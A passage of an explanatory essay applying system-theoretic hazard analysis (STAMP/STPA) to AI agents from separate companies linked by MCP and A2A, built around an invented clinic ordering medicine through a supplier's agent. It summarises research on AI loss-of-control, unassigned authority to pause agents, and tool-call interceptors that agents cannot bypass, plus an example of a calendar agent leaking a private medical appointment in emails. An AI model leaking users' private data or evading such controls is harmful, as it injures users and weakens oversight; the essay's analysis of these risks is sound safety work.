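# Safety control structures for AI agents from different organizations with no common designer

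## Safety as control, and agents that no one designed together

System-theoretic safety engineering treats accident prevention as a problem of control. On this view, losses happen when nobody keeps the behavior of the whole system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works. Engineers use the approach widely in aviation, defense and car making, where somebody designs the system and is responsible for it. AI agents do not always have such a designer. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a step toward a goal, takes the step with whatever tools it has, observes the result and repeats. Companies have begun to use open protocols to connect their agents to agents that other companies built and run. Nobody designed the combined system, and often nobody has the authority to change it, so it is unclear who can do the work that safety engineering assigns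 to a designer.

### Safety as a property of the whole

The approach is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In their handbook for STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, Leveson and Thomas (2018) collect accidents in which it is hard to name any component that failed. One involved car ferries serving islands on the coast of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The device therefore disabled the cars during the ferry crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to drag them ashore. The device and the ferries both worked, but the accident involved two organizations, neither of which had designed the other's equipment.

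Older methods of hazard analysis, such as fault trees, would have trouble with the ferry. They break a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the estimates. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect effects between the parts, and the analyst must be able to consider their interactions two at a time. An object's weight meets these conditions, since one can weigh the pieces and add the results. Safety in a system full of software mostly doesn't meet them, because it is an emergent property, one that arises from the way the parts interact and that no single part has.

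STAMP therefore starts from safety constraints, conditions that the whole system must never violate. Stakeholders first name the losses they will not accept. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that lead to such a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, and rewrites each one as a constraint. For example, "aircraft come closer than the minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep the minimum separation." A second kind of constraint applies when the first has been violated. If two aircraft do come too close, someone or something must detect it and keep them from colliding. Both kinds state what must hold without specifying the means, such as radar or a warning device.

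### The control loop and the levels above it

The constraint needs a controller, which is STAMP's term for whatever enforces it, whether a person, a program or a government office. A controller needs a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of the process, and feedback about its state. These four requirements go back to the cybernetics of the 1950s. An air traffic controller's goal is to keep aircraft apart, the means are instructions to the crews, the model is a picture of where every aircraft is and where it is heading, and the feedback comes from radar and radio.

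People tend to overlook the model, which in software may be only a few variables. On the Mars Polar Lander, one of the handbook's examples, the program that ran the descent engines had to shut them off when sensors on the legs signaled touchdown. When the legs unfolded, the sensors sent a false touchdown signal. The program then shut off the engines 40 meters up, which was the correct command for a spacecraft on the ground, as its model wrongly indicated.

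Control loops are stacked, so the controller at one level is the controlled process of the level above. The full arrangement of controllers, commands and feedback is the control structure. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) traces one accident up through such a structure. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, during a restart after the crew had replaced its catalyst. At the level of the machinery, the ethylbenzene that warmed the reactor reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. An automatic system closed the path to the flare to keep liquid out, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. The relief valves worked too, but they could not release the gas fast enough.

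The operators, one level higher, added heat because the reactor seemed slow to start. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with this catalyst. That had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and the company had never repeated the test. The change had already led to similar incidents, without an explosion, at other Shell installations. The Dutch regulators, at the top, had limited resources. They checked that the plant had the right procedures on paper and made a few spot checks on whether anyone used them. Leveson concedes that some of the reasoning about management is inference, because the official accident report gives no reasons for several of the decisions.

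For levels made up of people and offices, Leveson adds three notions from ordinary management. The controller has responsibility, its authority consists of the commands it may give, and accountability works at least partly through the feedback. At Moerdijk, one can identify all three at every level, even where the person or office did the job badly.

### Who draws the diagram

All of this presupposes someone who draws the control structure, as Leveson and Thomas acknowledge. They write that a system is "an abstraction conceived by the analyst," and that it is useful to draw its boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. The diagram places each controller directly above whatever it has authority over. The system engineers assign responsibilities to the controllers, then use these to work out which commands and feedback each one needs. An arrow in the diagram means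 that somebody has created, or will create, a channel for that command or feedback.

An arrow in an STPA diagram does not guarantee that anyone obeys, and much of the method consists of asking what happens when they don't. Controllers can also sit side by side and exchange information with no authority over each other, so the diagram could include two agents from rival firms.

STAMP also doesn't need a single owner. The handbook's example of a system with many independent organizations is the airspace. If every airline flew whenever and wherever it liked, too many planes would try to land at Chicago or Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so the remedy is to put air traffic control above them all. This works even though airlines compete and own their aircraft, because a state can impose the missing controller. STAMP does assume that somebody has the authority to add a controller above the others.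 Without such an authority, an analyst can still describe the system and identify the missing controller, but has nobody to report it to who could add one.

### Systems made of independent systems

Systems engineers faced this difficulty long before AI agents. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) proposed two criteria for a "system of systems." The first is operational independence, meaning that each component still does something useful when separated from the whole. The second is managerial independence, meaning that the components actually run separately, under managers with their own purposes. Size and distance don't matter, so an air defense network aboard one ship can qualify. A missile never does, however complex it is, because its motor isn't useful alone.

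Maier then sorted these systems by how they are controlled. In a directed system, someone builds and runs the whole for a set purpose, and the components can work alone but normally operate under central control. Most integrated air defense networks are directed systems. A collaborative system has agreed purposes and perhaps a central body, but that body cannot compel anyone. Maier's example was the Internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes its standards but cannot enforce them. Large carriers provide what enforcement there is by refusing traffic from networks that violate the standards. A virtual system, such as the World Wide Web or a national economy, has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose.

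Later writers added a fourth type between the first two. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), describes this "acknowledged" type, which has recognized objectives, a designated manager and some resources. Its members keep their own owners, budgets and development plans, and change only by agreement. Much of the field's early work focused on this type because existing engineering practice carried over to it. According to the article, most real systems of systems are collaborative or virtual. Some are "accidental," and nobody recognizes them as systems until they start to matter.

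Builders can easily misjudge a system's type, and Maier thought that many troubled projects had done so. Builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one expect members to cooperate across administrative boundaries and to act against their own interest, which members will not reliably do. Maier's example was the International Space Station. National agencies built its parts separately, yet the parts depended closely on each other. The station needed one Russian component to stay in orbit, and the integrating organization had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on time. Similarly, if an engineer assigns a safety constraint to a component whose owner has never accepted it, nothing enforces the constraint.

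Maier argued that the architect of such a system can control only the interfaces, the standards through which the components communicate: "There is nothing else to architect." For AI agents, the best-known interfaces are two open protocols. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body with more than 250 members, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

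The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. A weather service, for example, can run an MCP server. An application can look up what the server provides, then call a tool by name with details such as a city, and the server returns the result. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the main change in the July 2026 version is that each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so the application and server no longer maintain a session.

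The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, sends a message, and gets back either an answer or a task that it can track until the task ends. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, notes two features that affect control: no central operator runs A2A, and the remote agent is opaque. The requesting agent receives what the remote agent returns but cannot see its reasoning, memory or tools. In control-loop terms, the requesting agent can make a request and get some feedback, but it has to build its model of the remote agent from the outside.

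### Three tiers of governance

The protocols do not settle who is in charge, so the same two agents may meet under very different arrangements. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, sorts these arrangements into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

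Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organizations deploy agents under one set of rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from an intermediary such as a marketplace. Each organization governs only its own agents. In an open environment, no single authority governs all the agents. The parties distrust each other by default, and each contains and verifies every interaction. Any shared minimum rules come from polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies make rules and none has authority over all the others. An organization enters one of these three tiers by choosing to deploy agents there, regardless of its technical abilities. As it moves from the first tier to the third, others hold more of the controls it depends on.

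The same division appears outside AI. In *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, the software engineer Ian Sommerville complains that "directed" suggests authority no real organization has, since management is always partly negotiation. He instead sorts systems by their governance into organizational, federated and coalition types. These closely match the Australian tiers, except in the middle. Sommerville's federated members agree to binding decisions, but participation is voluntary and nobody can guarantee when, or whether, a member will carry a decision out. Reid and colleagues define their middle tier by a framework that binds everyone in it, and they leave aside cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Sommerville's version seems safer to plan around.

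Maier's types correspond only loosely to the tiers. An open environment is a virtual system, and the federated tier includes both acknowledged and collaborative systems. A set of agents under one owner may not be a system of systems, in which case ordinary STAMP analysis applies, with no special difficulty about authority.

### How common connected agents are

In mid-2026, most industry agents that were connected to each other at all were still in that easier position. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that multi-agent coordination by design was "rare." Firms had plenty of agents, but these worked separately, mainly on internal jobs whose output a person or a program could check, or on narrow customer-facing tasks. When one agent passed a query to another, often only one was active at a time. Coding assistants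 that start their own helpers were an exception. The finding rests on a small sample, as the acknowledgements thank ten people for consultation on industry practice.

Later accounts suggest that individual firms have made progress in connecting agents internally. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reported in November that DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialized agents to help prepare credit memos, and that agents at Duke Energy coordinate the simulations behind grid planning. Lorica warns that most such results come from vendors or the firms themselves. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, found that the median enterprise in a survey runs three agent-coordination platforms at once, partly out of distrust of any single vendor. A mix of vendors is therefore normal even where one firm governs all the agents.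 In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon describes moving three specialist agents behind A2A, but all of them were Eon's own.

There is less evidence of agents interacting between organizations. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the protocol is in production use in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. In its most concrete example, Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass tasks to agents inside other companies' apps, with WeChat among the first large apps to join. The foundation promotes the protocol and gives no usage volumes. Huawei also chose the standard for its own developer platform, which puts the case in the federated tier. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) provides an independent count. It probed 36.1 million Internet domains and collected 310 publicly deployed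 agent cards, fewer than one per 100,000 domains. Companies can also exchange cards through private registries, which a public probe may miss, so the figure is a better guide to open environments than to private partnerships. "Rare" already looks dated for agents within one firm, but it still seems right for agents that interact with unfamiliar agents on the open Internet.

A company can also end up in the open tier without designing or connecting anything. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers' own agents, built on systems such as OpenClaw, have started to appear as "users" of services that companies made for human customers.

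### A clinic, a supplier and a tool

In an invented example, a clinic uses a purchasing agent to stock its pharmacy, and a medicine supplier takes orders through a sales agent. Before ordering, the purchasing agent consults a tool, run by a third company, that lists which strengths of each medicine are in stock and their product codes. The two agents and the tool each come from a different vendor. The purchasing agent reaches the tool through MCP and the sales agent through A2A.

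The clinic is the purchasing agent's principal, the party the agent acts for. To the clinic, the supplier's agent is a counterparty agent, one that somebody else governs. The clinic has a sales contract with the supplier and a subscription to the tool. The supplier has no agreement with the tool company, and the vendors have none with each other.

The loss to avoid is a patient harmed by a wrong dose. One safety constraint that follows is that a medicine must never go onto the clinic's shelves in a strength other than the one its pharmacist asked for. Suppose the pharmacist asks for 5-milligram tablets. The clinic has the goal, the tool company has the model of which code stands for which strength, and the supplier has the means of acting, since its agent decides what goes into the box. Until somebody opens the parcel, the clinic's only feedback is the sales agent's own confirmation.

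## Hazard analysis of a system with no designer

An analyst can complete much of STPA for the clinic's ordering system before the lack of a designer causes problems. The method has four steps. The analyst states the losses, hazards and constraints, draws the control structure, identifies commands that could be unsafe, and works out what might cause each one. An analyst hired by the clinic can read the clinic's records, its contract with the supplier, the tool's documentation and the sales agent's card, but cannot see how the supplier or the tool company works internally.

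She works with two safety constraints. The strength constraint is that no medicine leaves the supplier unless its strength matches the prescription. In this example, the pharmacist requests 5-milligram tablets to fill one patient's prescription. The reserve constraint is that routine orders for an antidote must never cut into the 600 packs that hospitals in the region rely on as an emergency reserve. Three competing suppliers hold these packs in their warehouses and also sell the antidote routinely.

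### Losses, hazards and constraints

The clinic can represent its own patients, so it lists a wrong dose as a loss. It might not list the harm to an emergency patient who needs the antidote after it has run out, because that patient may be in a hospital the clinic has no dealings with. The supplier might add the loss of stock that expires unsold, which is a reason to keep less in reserve. Nobody has the job of bringing these people together to rank the losses, as a manager would inside one company.

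The two hazards are "a package leaves the supplier in the wrong strength" and "routine sales have taken the region's stock below 600 packs." Negating them gives the two constraints. The difficulty is deciding where to draw the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas would leave out anything its designers cannot control, such as the wind around a nuclear plant.

If the analyst includes only what the clinic controls in the system, the strength hazard narrows to "the wrong tablets go onto the clinic's shelves," which the pharmacist can prevent by opening the parcel. The reserve hazard disappears, because the clinic holds none of the reserve. An analyst at one of the suppliers would instead identify "our own stock is low." To keep both original hazards, the clinic's analyst has to include things that her client cannot change. The rest of the example assumes that she does.

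### The control structure

Each company has an ordinary chain of command. The pharmacist instructs the purchasing agent, and the supplier's managers set up the sales agent, which tells the warehouse what to dispatch. The order that passes between the two agents is harder to draw because, in an STPA diagram, the ability to trigger a response does not count as control. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but does not command it. A purchase order works in much the same way, since the supplier can turn it down. The analyst therefore draws the order as a sideways arrow between the two chains and adds another for the tool's answers, with no controller above both chains.

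Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change an analysis much, because an analyst who misses a problem when examining commands will find it later as faulty feedback. This is probably true of finding hazards, but less true of assigning responsibilities to each controller, which is the next task.

In the handbook's main example, engineers make an aircraft's brake control unit responsible for pulsing the brakes during a skid. The unit needs the wheel speeds to detect the skid. The clinic's analyst can reason the same way. Somebody must compare the packed tablets with the prescription before dispatch, which requires information from both the supplier, which has the box, and the clinic, which has the prescription. So the purchasing agent should send the prescribed strength in milligrams along with the product code, and the supplier should check it against the barcode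 on the packet. The analyst can recommend this, but she cannot assign the check to the supplier, whose contract mentions only product codes. She also does not know whether the supplier already makes such a check.

A controller for the reserve would need the stock levels of all three warehouses. No participant has all three, and competitors have reasons to keep theirs private, so this controller is an empty box on the diagram.

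### Unsafe control actions

A command is an unsafe control action if it leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and describe the list as provably complete. Each entry names the controller, the command and the context, and the context has to be the actual state of the world, whatever the controller believes. For the clinic, the analyst might write these:

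| Type | Strength constraint | Reserve constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The purchasing agent does not cancel an order after the pharmacist corrects the strength | A sales agent does not halt routine sales when only 600 packs remain in the region |
| Given | The sales agent orders dispatch when the product's strength differs from the prescription | A sales agent releases packs for a routine order when only 600 remain |
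| Too early, too late or out of order | The sales agent orders dispatch before it processes a correction | A sales agent halts routine sales after the region has already fallen below 600 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A standing weekly order continues after the doctor changes the dose | A sales agent lifts its halt on sales before stocks recover |

Each entry becomes a constraint on one controller. For example, the sales agent must not order dispatch when the product's strength differs from the prescription. Even if the supplier accepted this rule, its agent could not follow it, because it does not have the prescription. Every entry in the reserve column depends on a regional total that no agent has.

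The four types cover every way a command can be unsafe, but an analyst can apply them only to commands they know about. For instance, the supplier may let its agent substitute an "equivalent" product when something is out of stock. If the agent card doesn't list substitution, the clinic's analyst has no reason to ask when it would be dangerous, though an analyst at the supplier would probably find the command quickly.

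### Causal scenarios

The last step is to describe scenarios that could lead to a hazard. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, which can happen even when every program follows its specification. Suppose the supplier renumbers its catalogue without announcing it, and the code for 5-milligram tablets now stands for 10-milligram ones. The tool still returns the old code, and the purchasing agent uses it to place an order. The sales agent finds the code valid, has the 10-milligram tablets dispatched and confirms the order by repeating the code. The purchasing agent reports success because the code matches the one it sent.

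The scenario is incomplete if it says only that the tool's answer was out of date. Leveson and Thomas say the analyst must also explain why the feedback was wrong, since otherwise nobody can prevent the error. Here the explanation depends on how often the tool company copies the catalogue and whether anyone there checks for reused codes. The analyst can ask the company, but it doesn't have to answer.

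In other scenarios, the command is safe but a person or machine carries it out incorrectly. For example, the sales agent orders the 5-milligram tablets, but a warehouse worker takes a box from the next shelf. The supplier can investigate the mistake, while the clinic finds out when it opens the parcel.

The reserve can run short without anyone making a mistake. Suppose each of the three suppliers starts with 500 packs and has its own rule never to sell the last 100. If all three sell down to 100 in a busy week, the region has 300 packs left, half of its 600-pack reserve, and no supplier has broken its rule. Each supplier could hold back 200 instead, but somebody would have to choose that division, get three competitors to accept it, and work it out again when one of them stops stocking the antidote. Capping the size of the clinic's own orders would not help much, because other clinics order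 too.

### Trucks with different owners

Safety engineers met a similar problem in truck platooning, where a driver leads and other trucks follow automatically close behind. The trucks may come from different makers and belong to different companies. Axelsson and Kobetski adapted STAMP to such cases in *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking* (2018).

The model has three layers. The bottom layer contains the existing systems, here the trucks, each with an added component that lets it take part. The middle layer is a coordinator, which helps trucks find each other and restricts platooning on bad roads. The top layer contains the organizations that own the trucks and one more organization responsible for the whole. The analysis excludes the hazards of a truck driving alone and assumes as little as possible about how each truck works inside. It produces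 a list of requirements for each participant, which the participant's owner combines with its own requirements.

One chain of reasoning starts from an injury to someone in the platoon. The hazard is too short a gap between trucks. One unsafe control action is accelerating a following truck when the gap is already at its lower limit, which a faulty distance sensor could cause. Every truck must therefore check its distance reading against a second source and return to manual control if the two don't match.

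Another chain starts from a failure to save fuel, which the method also treats as a loss. The hazard is too long a gap, which can occur when the lead truck accelerates faster than a heavier one can follow. Axelsson and Kobetski suggest lining up the trucks in order of increasing acceleration, or having the slower truck report that it is falling behind so that the leader eases off. They acknowledge that reducing one of the two hazards tends to increase the other. Somebody has to set the distance, and the leader may have to slow down so that another company's truck can keep up.

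In the platooning case, the top layer includes a body that sets standards for trucks of different brands and an organization that runs the coordinator, so an analyst can send the requirements to them. The clinic's case has neither a coordinator in the middle layer nor a responsible organization at the top.

Their earlier paper, *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems* (Kobetski and Axelsson, 2017), had already shown how easily authority becomes unclear. It identified 34 unsafe control actions in a system of two trucks, their drivers and a central route manager. In one of them, the route manager fails to tell the trucks to separate when platooning is no longer allowed. But the system description didn't settle whether the driver or the truck's own controller had to act on a request to separate, and a driver might ignore it to save fuel.

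Kobetski and Axelsson also imagined two route managers, one on each side of a border. A late request from the first could reach the trucks after the second had taken over, while the second assumed the first had finished. They thought such problems could be solved once an analyst had pointed them out. They left a placeholder for a higher controller where they could not tell whether one existed.

### Hazards that the diagram leaves out

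An analyst who looks for hazards along the arrows of a control structure can also miss some. *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007), which comes from missile defense, argues that joining systems creates no new kinds of accident, only new ways for the old ones to happen. A destroyer could always fire at the wrong target, but once it takes target data from a patrol aircraft, it can also do so because those data are wrong. Redmond called such hazards emergent, since they belong to neither the ship nor the aircraft, and sorted them into useful classes.

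The SUCCESS Project Team (2020), a Swedish group that worked with Volvo on a quarry with self-driving haulers, checked which of these hazard classes STPA could find. STPA did well with interface hazards, in which a failure passes from one system to another through a defined channel. The outdated product code is an example.

The analysis could also find interoperability hazards if the analyst added a prompt for them. In these hazards, nothing fails, but the receiver understands a message differently from the sender. For example, a purchasing agent might order "10" and mean 10 tablets, while the sales agent reads it as 10 packs.

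Reconfiguration hazards come from the change from one arrangement to another. For example, the supplier might replace its sales agent while an order is open, leaving the new agent with no record of the pharmacist's correction. The quarry team found that STPA identified reconfiguration hazards only to a limited extent. The analyst would have to revise the diagram and search it again after each change, which the team expected to take enormous effort even for its single site.

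Two classes of hazard did not follow directly from the control actions, because the diagram lacks the necessary information. One is resource hazards, in which systems run short of something they share or claim the same part of it, as the three suppliers do with the antidote. The other is proximity hazards, in which one system affects another outside any defined channel. Redmond's examples are physical, such as radar that disturbs another system's electronics. For agents, a rough equivalent would be a web page that one company's agent writes for human customers. The purchasing agent finds the page in a search and picks up an old product code, although nobody intended the page to connect the two agents.

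The clinic's analysis includes the reserve constraint because the example began with it. An analyst who started from the arrows would have found none between the three suppliers. STPA starts from losses, so a hospital pharmacist at the first meeting would have raised the problem, which makes it more serious that nobody calls the meeting. Redmond also noted that the analysis of a system of systems is likely to be incomplete, and that an "appropriate authority" must accept whatever risk remains. No such authority exists for the clinic and its suppliers.

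### Axelsson's criticisms

After several years of such work, Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, still considered STAMP a useful basis but listed its shortcomings. STAMP needs a clear description of the system, and independent owners often haven't agreed on one. They may also withhold details for commercial reasons. The analyst then has to guess or wait for the facts, and waiting makes the design harder to change.

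The control diagram is also static, while members of a system of systems join, leave and regroup. Axelsson added that companies may update their software daily or even hourly, which is hard to combine with manual analysis. Agents that find each other through published cards could make the problem worse, because the clinic might deal with a different supplier on every order.

Another criticism concerns motive, because the members keep their own goals and may put them ahead of what they promised to the system as a whole. Axelsson therefore added incentives to the usual remedies of new controllers and new feedback. In the antidote example, a supplier that holds back 200 packs loses sales to one that doesn't. If it breaks its promise for that reason, an analyst who treats the breach as a technical fault will look for the wrong repair.

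Axelsson also proposed monitoring the running system and raising an alarm when it diverges from what the analysis assumed. This would help when the structure changes, but in the proposal the alarm goes to the owners of the system of systems, who then revise the design.

### STPA studies of AI

Recent STPA studies of AI seem mostly to cover systems within one organization. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues built a set of prompts for finding ways people could lose control of an AI system. They worked from a simple control loop and tried the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They listed systems with several AI agents and systems with no single controller among the cases they had not yet fully addressed.

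In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed a coding agent used inside a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They drew the system boundary around that one organization and still found four control actions that the documents assigned to nobody, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict the agent. The documents named someone who could widen the agent's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues note that the developers may have assigned these jobs without saying so in public. If they haven't assigned them, a developer can fix the gap by appointing someone, which the clinic cannot do for its supplier.

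In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) turned the results of an STPA into rules that software could enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works correctly.

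The analysis begins with what people value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt news, so a leak and a late notice are both losses. Emails must therefore leave out private information unless the user has authorized sharing it, and the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change.

A language model might not follow such sentences, so Doshi and colleagues restated them as conditions that a program can check. The privacy requirement became a rule about data flow. Event details are private to people who are not attending, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient isn't allowed to see. The requirement for prompt notice became a rule about sequence. After each call that changes an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

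A separate program would intercept every tool call before it runs, so that the agent could not bypass the rules. It would block some flows, require others, let safe ones through, and ask the user about doubtful cases. These decisions require information about what each tool does and how sensitive the data are. MCP offered only a few optional hints of this kind and advised clients to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to have a label stating at least what it can do (read or write, for example), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified.

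They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Its analysis program searches every sequence of events up to a set length for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence in which private data was flowing into an outside email. With them, it found no violation, and harmless sequences such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying people still worked. The result holds for a small model of the system, and the program that would intercept real calls was still at the planning stage.

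All of this assumes that one developer chooses the tools, writes the rules and installs the interceptor. Doshi and colleagues recognize part of the problem with separate owners. They write that a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but that labels in an open market would need further assurance, such as a list of approved vendors or certification before use. For the clinic, the important label would be "this code means 5 milligrams." That label was correct when the tool company wrote it. Certifying it in the spring would not protect the clinic after the supplier renumbered its catalogue in the summer, so somebody would also need to be responsible for keeping the label current.

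Labels alone would not be enough, because the dispatch command runs inside the supplier's system. The clinic could block its own agent from ordering a code whose labeled strength differs from the prescription. To stop a wrong dispatch, the supplier would need its own interceptor with a matching rule, and both companies would have to mean the same thing by "strength." The clinic could also require its agent to ask for confirmation, but it could not require the sales agent to give an informative answer. The interceptors could not protect the reserve even if both companies ran them honestly, because whether a sale of ten packs is safe depends on what two competitors sold that morning, which the call does not include.

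The clinic's analyst can therefore state the following constraints precisely, but she cannot give any of them an owner:

| Constraint | Who could carry it out | Why nobody has to |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the packed strength with the prescription before dispatch | The supplier, if the clinic sends the prescribed strength | The sales contract covers only product codes |
| Announce a changed product code before it takes effect | The supplier | The supplier has no agreement with the tool company |
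| Carry open corrections over when a company replaces its agent | The company that replaces it | No shared rule covers the handover |
| Keep 600 packs of the antidote in the region | The three suppliers together | Nobody sees the total or sets each supplier's share |

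## Giving one body authority over the whole

The clinic's analysis ended with four constraints that no company has to enforce. One answer is to treat each gap as an ordinary design defect and fix it by giving some body authority to enforce the constraint. A government could do this by law. A marketplace or card network could do it by contract, because it can turn away companies that reject its terms.

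### Responsibility that nobody holds

The argument for giving one body authority over the whole comes from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, which lists the ways control can break down at any level of an industry. The first is a missing constraint, or "unassigned responsibility for safety." On this view, a system of agents with no common designer has a familiar flaw that somebody should fix, and it doesn't need a new theory of accidents.

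Several of her examples come from places where the work of two groups meets. At one steel plant, accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. A signal that showed transport workers the furnace's state broke and stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. In another case, the US lost a Milstar military satellite after a typing error in a data file for its launch rocket. No testing group had checked the software with the real file, because each assumed that another group was doing it.

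Leveson cites the researcher Faverge's suggestion that such trouble grows with the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. The clinic and its supplier are an extreme case, since they have no common manager.

A common superior is not enough, though. In 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Both services belonged to the same task force, but an Army base controlled the helicopters and an Air Force base controlled everything else in the airspace. The helicopter crews could hear the fighter pilots only if the pilots switched their newer radios to an older mode, and this type of helicopter was missing from the pilots' list of aircraft that required the switch. The nearest office with authority over both services was far above the flight crews in the chain of command.

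Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* requires somebody to fill such gaps by distributing responsibility for safety appropriately, but it doesn't have to be a government. In aviation, manufacturers do most of the safety work and the certification authority checks that they do it. She considers it "a much better solution" for companies to take responsibility, because they directly control design and operations. If they can't or won't, the government has to step in. If it doesn't, people have to rely on the courts, which she thinks raises costs and can discourage innovation.

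Of the clinic's two main constraints, a supplier could enforce the one on strength if somebody made it accept the job, but no supplier could maintain the regional reserve alone, even if it were willing. Leveson's case for government is therefore stronger for the reserve.

### What public bodies have done

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive law that could apply. It sets binding rules for developers and deployers for specific uses of AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents fall under the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model, so the rules for those apply to agents.

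Most of the Act's rules, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them, started to apply on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The strictest requirements for AI systems cover "high-risk" ones, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Those requirements start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, examines how far the Act covers interactions between AI systems. The provider of a high-risk system must consider foreseeable risks before sale and analyze the system's interactions with other systems afterwards. But each provider analyzes only its own system's interactions, and the Act has no mechanism for providers to share their findings. After a serious incident, each provider reports what its own logs show.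 If both agents in the clinic example were high-risk, their vendors could each comply in full without either learning that the supplier had renumbered its catalogue.

The agents are probably not high-risk anyway, since ordering stock does not clearly match any of the listed uses. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 address one way of avoiding the category, which is to split a system into modules. Linked modules, including agents, count as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Nugteren points out that the guidelines do not cover separately controlled agents that cause harm together when no single company's configuration has a high-risk purpose. The clinic's case is of this kind.

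The rules for general-purpose models come somewhat closer to addressing the problem. A code of practice for their developers lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies to test for. But those tests examine one model at a time, and a developer cannot test its model against every agent it might interact with. Nugteren suggests that developers instead test how a model behaves in typical situations, such as receiving conflicting instructions or working with a system that has different goals.

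Under the EU's final transparency guidelines, an agent that is likely to deal with people must also disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, even if it is one of several agents working together, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. The sales agent would have to tell the pharmacist this if she contacted it herself. It does not have to tell the purchasing agent, because the duty is owed to people.

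*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that existing law already addresses the risks of agents in principle, although applying it takes dedicated analysis. That seems right for an agent considered by itself. For interactions between companies, the law gives each company duties but makes nobody responsible for the result. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary."

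Public bodies elsewhere have mostly issued guidance. Nugteren notes that Singapore's framework for agentic AI recognizes that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents, but its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The Australian study by Reid and colleagues identifies risks that no existing organization is positioned to handle, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything.

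Medicine may be a better starting point than general AI law. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* considers future AI that coordinates many devices around a patient, and argues that regulators should treat the combination as a system of systems. They would still approve each device, and would also regulate the coordinating AI as a supervisory layer that changes over time. Current EU rules assume that a combination of medical devices stays fixed. An intensive care unit belongs to a hospital, which could answer to the regulator for the whole system. To apply the same idea to the clinic's orders, a regulator would first have to choose who answers for them.

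### Rules as a condition of membership

A private body can impose rules without waiting for a law. Reid and colleagues divide the shared controls in their federated tier into an agreement layer, which binds the organizations, and an infrastructure layer, which is the shared environment where their agents operate.

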